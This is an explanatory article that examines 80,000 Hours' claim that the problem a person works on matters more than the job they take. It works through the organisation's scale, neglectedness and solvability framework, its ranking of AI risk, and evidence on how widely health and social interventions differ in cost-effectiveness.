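# 80,000 Hours' claim that the problem you work on matters more than the job you take

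## What 80,000 Hours claims about problems and jobs

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. Its name refers to the number of hours in a typical career, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The organisation claims that the problem you work on is usually the largest factor in how much good your career does, ahead of the job you take and how well you do it (the "problem-first claim"). A problem, or problem area, is a broad issue such as global health, factory farming or risks from AI. A problem is pressing if one more person or one more dollar would do a lot of good there.

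### How the organisation came to the claim

Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started 80,000 Hours at Oxford in 2011. Todd was studying physics and philosophy and had a job lined up in investment management, and MacAskill was a doctoral student in philosophy. In *Why read this guide?*, the introduction to 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, Todd recalls a lunchtime seminar where the ethicist Toby Ord showed how widely the cost of saving a life varies between countries and treatments. Todd and MacAskill gave a lecture on what this might mean for choosing a career. Five of the about 30 people in the audience decided to change their plans completely, and several asked the two to start an organisation. It was called High Impact Careers for about its first year, according to EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*.

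The podcast Clearer Thinking credits Todd with helping to start the effective altruism movement in Oxford that same year. Effective altruism is a community of people who use evidence and reason to look for the best ways to help others. 80,000 Hours still considers itself part of that community, and until April 2025 it was a project of the Effective Ventures group, which also included the Centre for Effective Altruism.

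Much of the early advice was about jobs. According to the EA Forum entry, the organisation at first strongly emphasised earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and turned towards direct work from around 2015. The idea that the problem might matter more came after the health data. Todd says the staff then compared dozens of problems and found that some had stakes hundreds of times larger than others and received hundreds of times less attention. AI has topped their ranking since 2016, and they have put most of their effort into it since early 2025.

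80,000 Hours writes mainly for people aged 18 to 45 in English-speaking countries, mostly the US and UK, who have real options and enough security to make helping the world one of their main goals. Someone with one job offer and rent to pay can't do much with the claim, even if the gap between problems is large and real.

### The wording from 2022 to 2026

In April 2022, 80,000 Hours' *Starter guide* called the choice of issue "likely the biggest driver of your impact". The organisation also has a standing article, *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver*, in a series on the foundations of its advice. The article's title is unhedged, but its text says the choice "will probably be the biggest driver" and counts how pressing the problem is as "often the most important" of several factors.

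The 2023 edition of 80,000 Hours' career guide was more cautious. Its fifth part, *The world's biggest problems*, said the choice of problem "might be the single biggest factor". A July 2023 newsletter from 80,000 Hours, *Why many people underrate investigating the problem they work on*, said only that thinking about which problem to work on "may matter more than you realise".

By May 2026, 80,000 Hours had changed "might be" to "is probably". The rewritten fifth part of the guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, calls the choice of problem "probably the single biggest factor", and the 2026 home page calls it "probably the largest factor". The guide's wording became firmer between the last two editions, but it is about as strong in 2026 as it was in 2022, so there isn't much of a trend over the whole period. The one clear exception is a line in the exercises at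 the end of the 2026 chapter, which says without a hedge that the choice of problem "becomes the most crucial determinant" later in a career.

"Probably" expresses doubt about whether the claim is true, while "often" allows that even if it is true in general, it will fail for some people. The *Starter guide* says 80,000 Hours is "rarely more than about 70% confident" in its answers to questions like these. If that still holds, "probably" leaves a substantial chance that some other factor matters most.

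### Impact as a product of three factors

In the foundations article 80,000 Hours makes the impact of a career depend on three things:

- how pressing the problem is
- how large a contribution the career path allows a person to make to it
- personal fit, meaning the person's chance of excelling in the work, measured against others likely to take it

The second factor covers what people usually think about when they compare jobs. A senior official can direct more money and attention than a trainee, and a researcher makes more progress with a promising approach than with a hopeless one.

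The factors multiply. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Why some of your career options probably have 100x the impact*, finding a problem where extra resources are three times as effective, and a path that lets you contribute three times as much, gives you nine times the impact. A score near zero on any one factor brings the total close to zero. A brilliant researcher therefore achieves nothing on a problem where nothing helps, as does a hopeless researcher on the most pressing problem.

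In a product, the factor with the widest spread does most to settle which options come out on top. Suppose problems differ 100-fold and jobs differ 5-fold, with personal fit the same throughout. There are four combinations:

| | Weaker job (1) | Better job (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Less pressing problem (1) | 1 | 5 |
| More pressing problem (100) | 100 | 500 |

The weaker job on the more pressing problem does 20 times as much good as the better job on the other problem. Someone who chooses only the job carefully and leaves the problem to chance can gain a factor of 5, compared with a factor of 100 for someone who chooses only the problem carefully. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, where factors add, the 100 contributes 2 and the 5 contributes about 0.7, so the problem accounts for roughly three quarters of the range.

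If the two numbers were swapped, the same arithmetic would make the job matter more than the problem. The problem-first claim therefore rests on the factual premise that problems differ more than paths and fit do, and this must be true of the options a particular person really has.

80,000 Hours' own figures support that premise less firmly than the slogan suggests. In its article on career options, the last in a series that staff stopped updating in 2023, the organisation reckons that some problems are hundreds of times more neglected than others relative to their scale, and that some paths allow 100 times as large a contribution as others. The 2023 edition of its guide suggests that a great fit with an area might make more than a tenfold difference. On those numbers, the choice of problem matters only slightly more than the choice of path, far less than the 20 to 1 ratio in the table.

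Some of this comes from how 80,000 Hours counts the factors. The *Starter guide* had four because 80,000 Hours then counted the effectiveness of the solution separately from leverage, the amount of money, attention and skill a person can bring to it. Combining two factors produces one that varies more than either did alone, so whether the problem comes first depends partly on how finely the other factors are divided.

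The factors can also conflict. A person who switches to a more pressing problem may give up years of experience, and with it some fit and seniority. In one case from the foundations article, 80,000 Hours advised someone choosing between a senior post in international development policy and a start at the bottom in emerging technology policy. The staff thought technology policy was the more pressing area, but they recommended the development post because it was a better fit and they thought the person could contribute about 100 times as much there.

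### How large the differences are

In its foundations article, 80,000 Hours argues that some issues are over 100 times bigger than others, and that some are over 100 times more neglected, meaning that far fewer people and dollars already go to them. The most important issues often seem to be the most neglected as well. Multiplying the two differences gives the biggest figure, which is that work on some problems does, on paper, over 10,000 times as much good as work on others.

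The staff don't recommend acting on that figure. They suggest behaving as if the differences were "more like 1,000-fold". A note in the 2026 book from 80,000 Hours gives reasons for marking such estimates down:

- Big, neglected problems tend to be harder to solve.
- Options that measured best tend to do worse when someone measures them again, because luck helped the first result. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.
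- Other thoughtful people rank problems differently, which is a reason for modesty about one's own ranking.
- Benefits spill over from one issue to another. A richer America, for instance, gives more foreign aid.

The note gives no number for any of these reasons. The working figure of 1,000 is a judgement about how much to discount, and someone else could easily choose 100.

Even the discounted figure implies a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few options are so much better than the rest that they account for much of the total. For example, if a year of work did one unit of good on each of 99 problems and 200 units on one other, that one problem would account for about two thirds of the total good, and a person choosing at random would miss it 99 times in 100. 80,000 Hours thinks most people picture a much flatter distribution, where some problems are more pressing than others but most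 are pretty good.

The foundations article also breaks the spread into two steps. Moving from a typical social issue in a rich country to global poverty might multiply a person's impact by 10 to 100. Moving from global poverty to existential risk might multiply it by 10 to 100 again, for a combined factor of 100 to 10,000.

The first step draws on studies of cost-effectiveness, which is the good done per unit of money or labour. Health economists measure that good in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) gained or disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted. A QALY is a year of healthy life, and a DALY is a year of healthy life lost. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd calculates the multiplier from two factors. The poorest people in the world are over 20 times poorer than poor people in rich countries, so resources should go about 20 times as far helping them.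 Choosing the best health programmes adds perhaps another factor of 5, which brings the multiplier to 100.

Todd then checks the result against the cost of saving lives. Britain's National Health Service and many US agencies will pay over $30,000 for an extra year of healthy life, or over $1 million to save a life. GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities, has identified some that can save a child's life for about $3,000. The difference is about 300-fold, though this comparison covers only short-run health benefits.

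The 100-fold difference overstates how much the choice of problem matters, because a factor of 5 comes from choosing a good intervention, or specific way of tackling the problem, within global health. A person could also choose a good intervention within a rich country. 80,000 Hours concedes in a note that the difference between the best ways of helping poor people in each place "should be more like 20-fold". Only that 20-fold difference, which is still large, comes from the choice of problem.

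The second step is more speculative. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Todd compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but far worse if everyone who might have lived later counts too. Longtermism, the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority, depends on how much weight those later people deserve. Rejecting longtermism would make the second step smaller but not eliminate it, since a 10% chance of everyone dying means some 800 million expected deaths among people now alive.

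These multipliers have changed more over time than the adjectives have. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that the organisation's 2016 scores put AI risk over a thousand times above health in developing countries. The 2026 book from 80,000 Hours puts AI "plausibly another 100 times" above global health. Some of that fall is to be expected, because many more people work on AI risk now. But the book also uses the top of the range, 100, for both steps. Multiplying them gives 10,000, the figure that the foundations article advises against acting on.

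### Room for other choices

80,000 Hours does not think everyone should work on AI, and its staff complain in the foundations article that people often assume it does. Its 2026 book says that an amazing opportunity on a second-tier issue is better than a mediocre one on a top issue, and that a burned-out person won't have much impact on anything. Its newsletter gives the example of Gregory Lewis, who thinks AI risk is probably the most pressing problem in the world but works on preventing catastrophic pandemics, partly because of a background as a doctor. The staff recommend that the effective altruism community as a whole spread its people over many problems.

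80,000 Hours asks people not to settle too early. The people it advises are often tempted by an issue they consider second-tier because it looks easier to enter. 80,000 Hours argues that if working on the top-tier issue might have 10 times the impact, it is often worth spending some time testing one's fit there first, even though it may not work out.

80,000 Hours says beginners can take time to choose a problem, since people's views on these questions often take several years to develop. Before about age 30, it is often more important to build career capital (the skills, connections and credentials that raise a person's later impact), and a broad sense of which issues might matter is usually enough. The 2026 book from 80,000 Hours suggests spending at least a couple of days on the question early on. However, the staff recommend thinking harder about the problem before making a commitment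 that is hard to undo, such as a specialised PhD or a career in medicine.

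## The theoretical argument: scale, neglectedness and solvability, applied to AI risk

It is hard to test directly whether problems differ more in impact than jobs do. Researchers can't run a trial to measure how much a year of work lowers the risk of nuclear war, as they can to measure the effect of malaria nets. 80,000 Hours therefore splits the value of an extra year's work into three quantities that people can estimate separately: scale, neglectedness and solvability. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, created the first version of this method. 80,000 Hours then developed it with the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, according to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*.

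### Deriving the formula

Suppose that solving a whole problem would do an amount of good S (its scale), and that R people work on it now. Suppose also that doubling their number would solve a share s of what remains (its solvability). Doubling means adding R people. Together the newcomers do S × s of good, so on average each of them does:

> good done per extra person = S × s ÷ R

The smaller R is, the more neglected the problem is, and the more each newcomer achieves.

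80,000 Hours expresses the good done per extra person working on a problem as the product of three ratios. Scale is the good done per share of the problem solved, solvability is the share solved per percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one extra person represents. The other units cancel when the three are multiplied, which they didn't in an earlier version because staff scored solvability on a qualitative scale. 80,000 Hours later redefined solvability as the share of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve, crediting the work of Owen Cotton-Barratt at the Future of Humanity Institute in particular.

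Because the terms cancel, the formula gives no more information than a direct estimate of the good done per extra person. Someone who already knows what another $1 million would do against malaria doesn't need the formula. It helps only when a direct estimate isn't possible and the three parts are easier to guess, as with AI risk.

### Why the formula divides by current resources

The equation holds by definition, whatever the returns to effort look like. But neglectedness is a useful guide only if solvability stays roughly constant as a field grows. It does if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort brings the same amount of progress. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* compares a problem that receives $1 billion a year with one that receives $10 billion. Doubling the effort costs ten times as much on the better-funded problem and solves the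 same share of each, say 10%. If the two problems are equally large, a dollar therefore does ten times as much good on the less-funded one.

If progress is k × ln(R), the next person adds k ÷ R. Doubling R adds k × ln(2), which is the share s, so the next person solves about 1.44 × s ÷ R of the problem. That is more than the average for people added during the doubling, because the earliest newcomers take the best remaining opportunities. The 1.44 is the same for every problem, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

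There is good evidence that returns diminish. 80,000 Hours reports that expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300, while the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost about $3,000 per life. Donors and governments have since funded most of the cheaper opportunities.

That doesn't show that returns diminish logarithmically. 80,000 Hours thinks this is the most plausible shape, but says returns might diminish faster or slightly slower. The shape matters most when one field has far more people than another. If the value of an extra person fell with the square root of R, a field with a hundredth of the people would offer 10 times as much per person, compared with 100 times under logarithmic returns.

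The logarithmic pattern can apply even to problems that pay off all at once, such as finding a vaccine. Suppose nobody knows how much work a vaccine needs, and the answer is as likely to lie between 100 and 200 person-years as between 1,000 and 2,000. Each doubling of total effort then brings the same chance of success. For one-off problems, R should count all the work ever done. For malaria nets, which last only two years, recent spending is the better measure.

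### Scoring

80,000 Hours scores the factors on a logarithmic scale, so the scores add, and two points mean a factor of ten. Here is one sum:

| Factor | Score | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 14 | Solving the problem gains 1 billion QALYs a year |
| Neglectedness | 8 | 100 full-time staff work on it |
| Solvability | 6 | Doubling the effort solves 10% of it |
| Total | 28 | One extra person gains 1 million QALYs a year |

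The total is correct, because another 100 staff would solve 10% of the problem, which is worth 100 million QALYs, or 1 million per staff member.

The staff warn against putting weight on absolute figures like that last one and use the scores only to compare problems. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a comparison only if the scores differ by at least 4 points, a factor of 100. It treats a gap of 3 points, a factor of about 30, as a close call. Under this demanding standard, a person who found that one problem scored ten times better than another would have to treat them as roughly equal, and could reasonably choose between them based on the job.

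80,000 Hours has two more reasons for discounting 10,000-fold differences between problems, which are gaps of 8 points. A very high score may come from an unnoticed mistake. The future is also so unpredictable that work on an apparently minor problem could prove very useful, which limits how much more valuable work on any other problem can be.

80,000 Hours later stopped publishing scores for its list. Arden, writing as the organisation's website director, said the estimates behind the scores weren't really driving the staff's views and the numbers looked misleadingly precise. By then, Arden was ranking problems by combining staff and adviser surveys, internal discussion and the previous ranking, without a formula. The framework still "substantially drives our views", Arden wrote, but an outsider can't reproduce the ranking by calculation.

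### How AI reached the top of the list

AI has been first on 80,000 Hours' list since 2016, but for years its entry was mainly about systems that might develop goals at odds with human interests. In June 2025, according to *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, the staff added AI-enabled power grabs near the top. In these scenarios, a small group or a government uses AI to gain extraordinary power and perhaps keep it. The staff also folded nuclear weapons into great power conflict and removed three "meta" problems, including building effective altruism and research into global priorities. These had always been hard to rank against the rest because they are ways of getting better at solving other problems.

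The menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, a page last modified in September 2026, lists the core problems in this order:

1. Loss of control of AI
2. Extreme power concentration
3. Engineered pandemics
4. Great power conflict
5. Factory farming
6. Global health
7. Climate change

The 2026 book from 80,000 Hours describes the top three problems as nearly tied. A separate group of "emerging priorities" on the list includes the moral status of digital minds, space governance and catastrophic misuse of AI.

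### AI risk in the framework's terms

The argument for the scale of AI risk is that losing control of advanced systems could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity. Todd's argument for its solvability is more modest. He writes in the book that many concrete research projects seem likely to help at least a bit, and that many small improvements together could reduce the risk a lot.

Neglectedness is the factor with the most data. Todd estimates that about 1,000 people research AI alignment (making AI systems act as intended) and control (limiting the damage if they don't). The figure comes from a 2025 count by Stephen McAleese, who found about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) considers that count too low because it covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. Qureshi estimates that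 a few thousand people work on the most important risks from advanced AI. For comparison, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

80,000 Hours puts government and grant funding at about $1 billion a year for AI alignment and control, $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics and $100 billion for climate change. The figures are rough, and those for AI and pandemics are deliberately high.

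From these numbers, Todd argues that AI risk gets less than 1% of the resources that global health gets. If the two problems were equally large and equally solvable, logarithmic returns would make an extra person about 100 times as effective on AI. Todd then adjusts upwards for the scale of an existential risk, and downwards because AI is less tractable and because very large differences deserve suspicion. The book's figure is still roughly 100, so Todd in effect assumes that the adjustments cancel out, though he concedes that how they net out is "a difficult question".

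The scoring rules give a similar answer on neglectedness alone. AI gets 6 points for 1,000 staff but only 4 for $1 billion, and 80,000 Hours uses the lower score because most of the resources are money. Global health scores about 5 points lower than AI, based on the organisation's older figure of about $300 billion a year. This gap is just above the 4-point threshold, provided AI doesn't lose more on solvability than it gains on scale.

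### How far the ranking needs longtermism

80,000 Hours judges scale mainly by what a problem means for future generations, but extinction would also kill the roughly 8 billion people alive today. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would therefore save about 80 million of them in expectation.

The table's numbers are assumed for illustration. One assumption is that a cut in extinction risk takes 100,000 person-years of work, or 10,000 people working for ten years.

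| Assumed cut in extinction risk | Present lives saved, in expectation | Lives per person-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | 800 |
| 0.1 points | 8 million | 80 |
| 0.01 points | 800,000 | 8 |

Someone who spent the year in a well-paid job and gave $100,000 to a charity that saves a life for $3,000 would save about 33 people. AI work saves far more people than that in the top row and fewer in the bottom row. The two options break even at a cut of about 0.04 points, and nobody has measured whether the real effect is larger or smaller. Todd finds the top row plausible. If it is correct, 10,000 people would save 8,000 lives each, perhaps 20 times what a person could save by earning to give for global health over a career.

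A one-percentage-point cut in risk is more ambitious when the total risk is smaller. Qureshi cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in which the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster from AI at 5% or more. If the risk is 5%, a one-point cut removes a fifth of it. Growing the field from 1,000 people to 10,000 takes a little over three doublings, so each doubling would have to remove about 6% of the problem. That earns between 5 and 6 points for solvability, a high score for a field where, as Todd admits, it is much harder to tell whether anyone is making progress than in global health.

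The ranking can therefore hold without longtermism, but only if AI safety work is fairly effective. Some people find that plausible. One example in the book is Neel Nanda, a maths undergraduate who was sceptical of longtermism but decided that advanced AI threatened people alive today. He now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally.

Even the bottom row looks good under longtermism because it counts future generations, and in Todd's simplified figures, 100 million more years of civilisation would mean a million of them. But an objection associated with the philosopher David Thorstad is that preventing one catastrophe secures those generations only if later risks stay low too. Discussing this argument, Arden accepted that the value of reducing existential risk is probably not "astronomical", though still very high.

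### Neglect as a sign of difficulty

A field may be small because capable people looked at it and decided they could do little. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of ill health in some way. Few institutes work on preventing it, partly because many scientists think it is very hard to solve.

80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, but argues that bad reasons are common. Future generations can't vote or buy anything, so governments and markets undervalue them, and a person who cares about them more than others do should find good opportunities left over. Qureshi adds that companies face pressure to develop AI quickly and that politicians respond to election cycles.

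These explanations are convincing for risks that fall on outsiders or on people not yet born. They are weaker where AI companies have their own reasons to fix a fault, since customers also want systems that do as they are told. The book notes that some people, often at AI companies, expect developers to address safety concerns in the normal course of building the systems. If they are right, people other than the 1,000 or so Todd counts are already doing much of the relevant work. 80,000 Hours doesn't include this indirect effort when it assesses neglectedness. It lowers solvability instead, since people elsewhere may already have tried the promising ideas. So even though few people work directly on AI safety, its solvability score should be lower than it would be if nobody else were working on related problems.

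### Where one problem ends and another begins

Narrowly defined problems tend to score better. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a motivated person could change a problem's score by redefining the problem. The remedy is to compare problems of similar breadth and to use the same definition of a problem when measuring its scale and its neglectedness.

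Todd's comparison is not fully consistent in what it counts for each problem. The 100-fold step up to AI starts from a person working on one of the best global health interventions, but the 1% figure uses the resources of global health as a whole. For AI, the threat includes misuse and seizures of power, but the count of 1,000 people covers only work on alignment and control. Using 3,000 people, in line with Qureshi's "few thousand", would cut the estimated value of an extra person by two-thirds.

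Crowded problems can also contain neglected solutions. The essay *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* gives nuclear war as an example. Funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing it, but only a small fraction goes to work such as finding foods that could grow without sunlight after a war. Someone who ruled out nuclear war because of its total budget would overlook that work.

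A commenter explaining 80,000 Hours' approach replied that problems differ in effectiveness more than solutions do, but agreed that a great solution to a second-tier problem can beat an average solution to a top one. The commenter also pointed out that the best solution is likely to change over 5, 10 or 20 years, so a problem is a steadier target for a long career plan. That is a good reason for a student to think in terms of problems, but a much weaker one for someone choosing between two job offers, who can look at the solution each employer is working on.

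Identifying a neglected solution is also harder than it sounds. The essay's other main example is protecting rainforests, which it describes as the work of "only a lonely few organizations". Another commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as such natural solutions.

### Very small fields and guessed solvability

Returns may increase while a field is tiny. A field with a dozen people may have no mentors, employers or agreed list of questions, so each person who joins can make the next more useful. 80,000 Hours accepts that this can happen when fewer than 100 people work on an issue, though it expects diminishing returns in broad areas. But early work on a new problem has extra value because it shows whether the problem deserves more attention.

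Well over 100 people now work on alignment and control research, but only tens focus directly on AI-enabled concentration of power, so dividing by R is least reliable for the part of AI risk that looks most neglected. The formula also fails for a problem that nobody works on, because R would be zero. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

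Solvability is the weakest input of the three. For established health programmes, past results are a guide. For problems that need new techniques, 80,000 Hours relies on judgement, ideally informed by a survey of experts. It treats a 10% chance of solving the whole problem as equal to a certain 10% reduction. AI experts disagree widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the only answer is to stop building generally capable AI, while others think alignment is achievable with a lot of research and care. If one reasonable person thinks doubling the effort would solve 10% of the problem and another thinks 0.1%, their scores differ by 4 points. That is as large as the gap 80,000 Hours requires before it trusts a comparison, so disagreement about solvability alone can erase AI's lead over global health.

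### What AI's growing popularity does to its score

In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about an AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Since then prominent scientists and the Pope have voiced concern, and the field has grown. Each tenfold increase in people or funding lowers the neglectedness score by 2 points, and a threefold increase lowers it by about 1. The score excludes the hundreds of billions of dollars spent each year on making AI more powerful, because that spending isn't meant to reduce the risks.

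In its book, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that AI risks have become less neglected and asks whether some stranger issue is now where AI safety was in 2015. One candidate it suggests is the treatment of digital minds, which only a handful of people work on.

Growth can also raise solvability, since a larger field has more mentors and better-tested methods. But people choosing a career now should also count those who will join after them, because making advanced AI safe is closer to finding a vaccine, which is done once, than to handing out bed nets every two years. 80,000 Hours suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now. If the field grew tenfold and nothing else changed, Todd's factor of 100 over global health would shrink to 10, a gap of 2 points, which is a close call under 80,000 Hours' own rule.

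## Measured differences in what interventions achieve

The figures for AI risk depend on guesses about a field where progress is hard to see. For hundreds of health treatments and programmes, researchers have estimated how much healthy life a dollar buys. Toby Ord introduced Todd to one set of these estimates before 80,000 Hours existed.

### Ord's comparison of health interventions

In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, Ord (2013) compared 108 health interventions in poor countries, using figures from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a 2006 World Bank volume. The volume measured lost health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Someone who is deaf for ten years, at a severity weight of one third, and then dies five years early loses 5 + 10 × 1/3, or about 8.3 DALYs.

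The interventions averted between 0.02 and 300 DALYs per $1,000, with a median of 5. The best was about 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. If a donor funded all of them equally, the top fifth would produce 80% of the benefit.

The gaps were large even within one disease. Among five ways of fighting HIV and AIDS, the least cost-effective was surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that AIDS can bring on. Antiretroviral drugs did 50 times as much good per dollar as the surgery. Preventing transmission during pregnancy did 5 times as much as the drugs, and handing out condoms did about twice as much as that. Educating high-risk groups such as sex workers did the most good per dollar, 1,400 times as much as the surgery.

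Ord warned that the true differences might be smaller, but pointed out that even if the best intervention were ten times worse than estimated and the worst ten times better, the best would still be 150 times as good as the worst. The gap between the best and the median is less robust, because if the best were ten times worse than estimated, it would be only 6 times as good as the median.

The comparison with the worst intervention isn't much help to someone making a choice, because nobody sets out to pick the worst. The ratio also grows without limit as the worst intervention's effect approaches zero. Someone picking at random should expect the mean, which in these data is 23 DALYs per $1,000, more than four times the median.

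### The same pattern in other fields

In 2023 Todd checked whether the pattern holds elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* collects the datasets Todd could find. These are the main ones:

| Dataset and unit | Median | Mean | Top 2.5% | Top 2.5% vs median | Top 2.5% vs mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries, second edition (DALYs per $1,000) | 5 | 23 | 250 | 52x | 11x |
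| Health in poor countries, third edition (DALYs per $1,000) | 4 | 17 | 170 | 38x | 10x |
| World Health Organization, average costs (DALYs per $1,000) | 12 | 29 | 310 | 25x | 10x |
| World Health Organization, incremental costs (DALYs per $1,000) | 7 | 41 | 670 | 93x | 16x |
| UK public health (QALYs per £1,000) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 120x | 15x |
| US social policies (benefit per dollar of cost) | 5 | 22 | 360 | 68x | 16x |
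| Education in poorer countries (adjusted school years per $100) | 0.64 | 7.1 | 140 | 220x | 20x |
| Climate policies (tonnes of CO2 avoided per $1,000) | 10 | 23 | 180 | 18x | 8x |

The top 2.5% of interventions are roughly 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the median and 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean. The education study covers 41 interventions and the climate study about 20, so the "top 2.5%" in each is a single intervention. The US row leaves out about 70 of some 370 policies because those 70 made people worse off overall.

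One possible counterexample comes from AidGrade, an organisation that pools the results of trials in international development. The effect sizes in its data roughly follow a normal bell curve, with only a slightly heavy upper tail. Todd replies that effect size differs from cost-effectiveness. An effect size can be the same for curing 20% of people of a cold as for curing 20% of people of cancer, and it leaves out costs, which often differ by factors of ten or a hundred. In the datasets Todd checked, dividing by cost widened the spread. Todd expects the same would happen with AidGrade's data but did not do the calculation, so those data are at most weak evidence against the pattern.

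The UK's Education Endowment Foundation includes costs in its figures, which makes their small spread harder to dismiss. Its top 2.5% of interventions are only 2.3 times as good as the median. Todd suggests this may be because the foundation covers few types of intervention, or because most of its figures average many studies and so contain less random error. If the second explanation is right, random error also accounts for some of the spread in the other datasets.

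### Why the best results shrink

Todd gives the example of 1,000 people who each buy a lottery ticket. After the draw, one ticket is worth a fortune and the other 999 are worth nothing, but beforehand they were all worth the same. Similarly, several health programmes may have looked equally promising at the start, and a table of results shows only which of them succeeded.

Measurement error adds to the problem because it leads to regression to the mean. Suppose an intervention measures 100 times as good as the median, and that true values and errors are both normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. To get the expected advantage on that scale, the measured advantage is multiplied by the square of the correlation between estimates and true values. The 100 times becomes about 40 times if the correlation is 0.9, and about 3 times if it is 0.5.

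Todd reports similar results from a method devised by the researcher Greg Lewis. A correlation of 0.9 halves the value of the top interventions, and a correlation of 0.5 divides it by 50. Todd thinks the original health estimates were much noisier than a correlation of 0.9 implies. Researchers he consulted would cut the figures for the better interventions by at least half, and perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

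Some estimates contained plain mistakes. The World Bank volume put treatment for intestinal worms at $3.41 per DALY, ranking it second among all interventions. GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet behind that number and found five errors, which it describes in *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*. One came from a table that had swapped the severity weights of two symptoms, so a modest loss of cognitive ability was counted as nearly as bad as blindness. Another came from using the number of children at risk of a symptom as the number who had it.

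Correcting all five gave $326.43 per DALY, or about 3 DALYs per $1,000, which is below the median for the whole volume. GiveWell considered that figure too harsh and put the real cost at $30 to $80. Todd says the top interventions as a group were still far above average after corrections.

Malaria nets have also been re-evaluated. In the original data, they averted 90 DALYs per $1,000. By 2022 GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets, could save a life for just under $5,000 in some countries. Counting a life as 30 DALYs, that is about 6 DALYs per $1,000, or one-fifteenth of the original figure. Todd attributes most of the fall to error in the first estimate and part of it to donors having used up the best opportunities. GiveWell still ranks the charity among its best. Six DALYs is barely above the original median of 5, although the median would probably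 fall too if GiveWell examined every intervention as closely.

### What the trials leave out

Other considerations suggest that the data understate the differences. How much an intervention achieves depends on where it is used. Nets do more good where more people would otherwise die of malaria, which kills people in Burkina Faso at about five times the rate in Kenya and 50 times the rate in India. Researchers also tend to test programmes that already look promising, so the weakest rarely appear in the data.

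The biggest omission is work that is hard to test in a trial, such as scientific research and lobbying governments. Todd thinks many of the most effective projects in the history of philanthropy were of this kind. Ord calculates that eradicating smallpox cost less than $15 per life saved, which makes it more cost-effective than every intervention in the 2006 volume. But smallpox is an example picked after eradication had succeeded, and nobody could be sure beforehand that it would.

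Todd guesses that the best 2.5% of measurable interventions in an area are really 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, with the lower end more likely. Including research, advocacy and other work that is hard to measure might widen the spread by another factor of 2 to 10. This second factor is much less certain than the first because it comes from Todd's impression of rough estimates.

The gain from careful selection is likely to be limited. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don't work?*, one programme in ten does 10 units of good and the rest do nothing. A random choice does 1 unit of good on average, so choosing with perfect information multiplies impact by ten. Real information is imperfect and the other programmes usually do some good, so 80,000 Hours expects a two- or threefold gain in most areas.

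In a 2020 survey, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked 45 experts how much more cost-effective the best charity helping the world's poorest people is than the average one. The experts' median answer was 100 times. Members of the public said about 1.5 times, according to Happier Lives Institute's *The best charities to donate to* (2025).

Todd's estimate and the experts' may conflict less than they seem to. The survey asked about the single best charity, while Todd's figure is for the top 2.5%. Some experts may have taken "average" to mean the median, or had past results in mind. Todd concedes that it would be reasonable to trust the experts instead. The survey covers only charities for the global poor, so it can't show how much global poverty differs from other problems.

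### Differences between problems

Most of these data compare interventions within one problem, but the problem-first claim is about how much a person gains by moving from one problem to another. The same datasets allow two comparisons between problems.

80,000 Hours treats health in poor countries and health in rich countries as separate problems. The average intervention in the original poor-country data is about 25 times as cost-effective as the average UK public health intervention, and more cost-effective than even the top 2.5% of UK interventions. The 25-fold figure compares DALYs per $1,000 with QALYs per £1,000, and since a pound is worth more than a dollar, the gap would be somewhat larger in a single currency. However, the top quarter of poor-country interventions account for about 85% of the summed cost-effectiveness used to calculate the mean, and their estimates are the most likely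 to shrink.

Among US social policies that did some good, education programmes returned an average of $27 in benefits per dollar, about four times the $6.80 returned by criminal justice programmes. The medians were much closer, at $7.80 for education and $4.80 for criminal justice.

The choice of problem clearly matters more in the health comparison, where switching from UK to poor-country health gives a 25-fold gain, compared with Todd's 3- to 10-fold gain for choosing well within an area. It doesn't in the US comparison, where switching from criminal justice to education gives a 4-fold gain, while picking from the top 2.5% of education programmes gives a 6-fold gain over the education average, before any correction for error.

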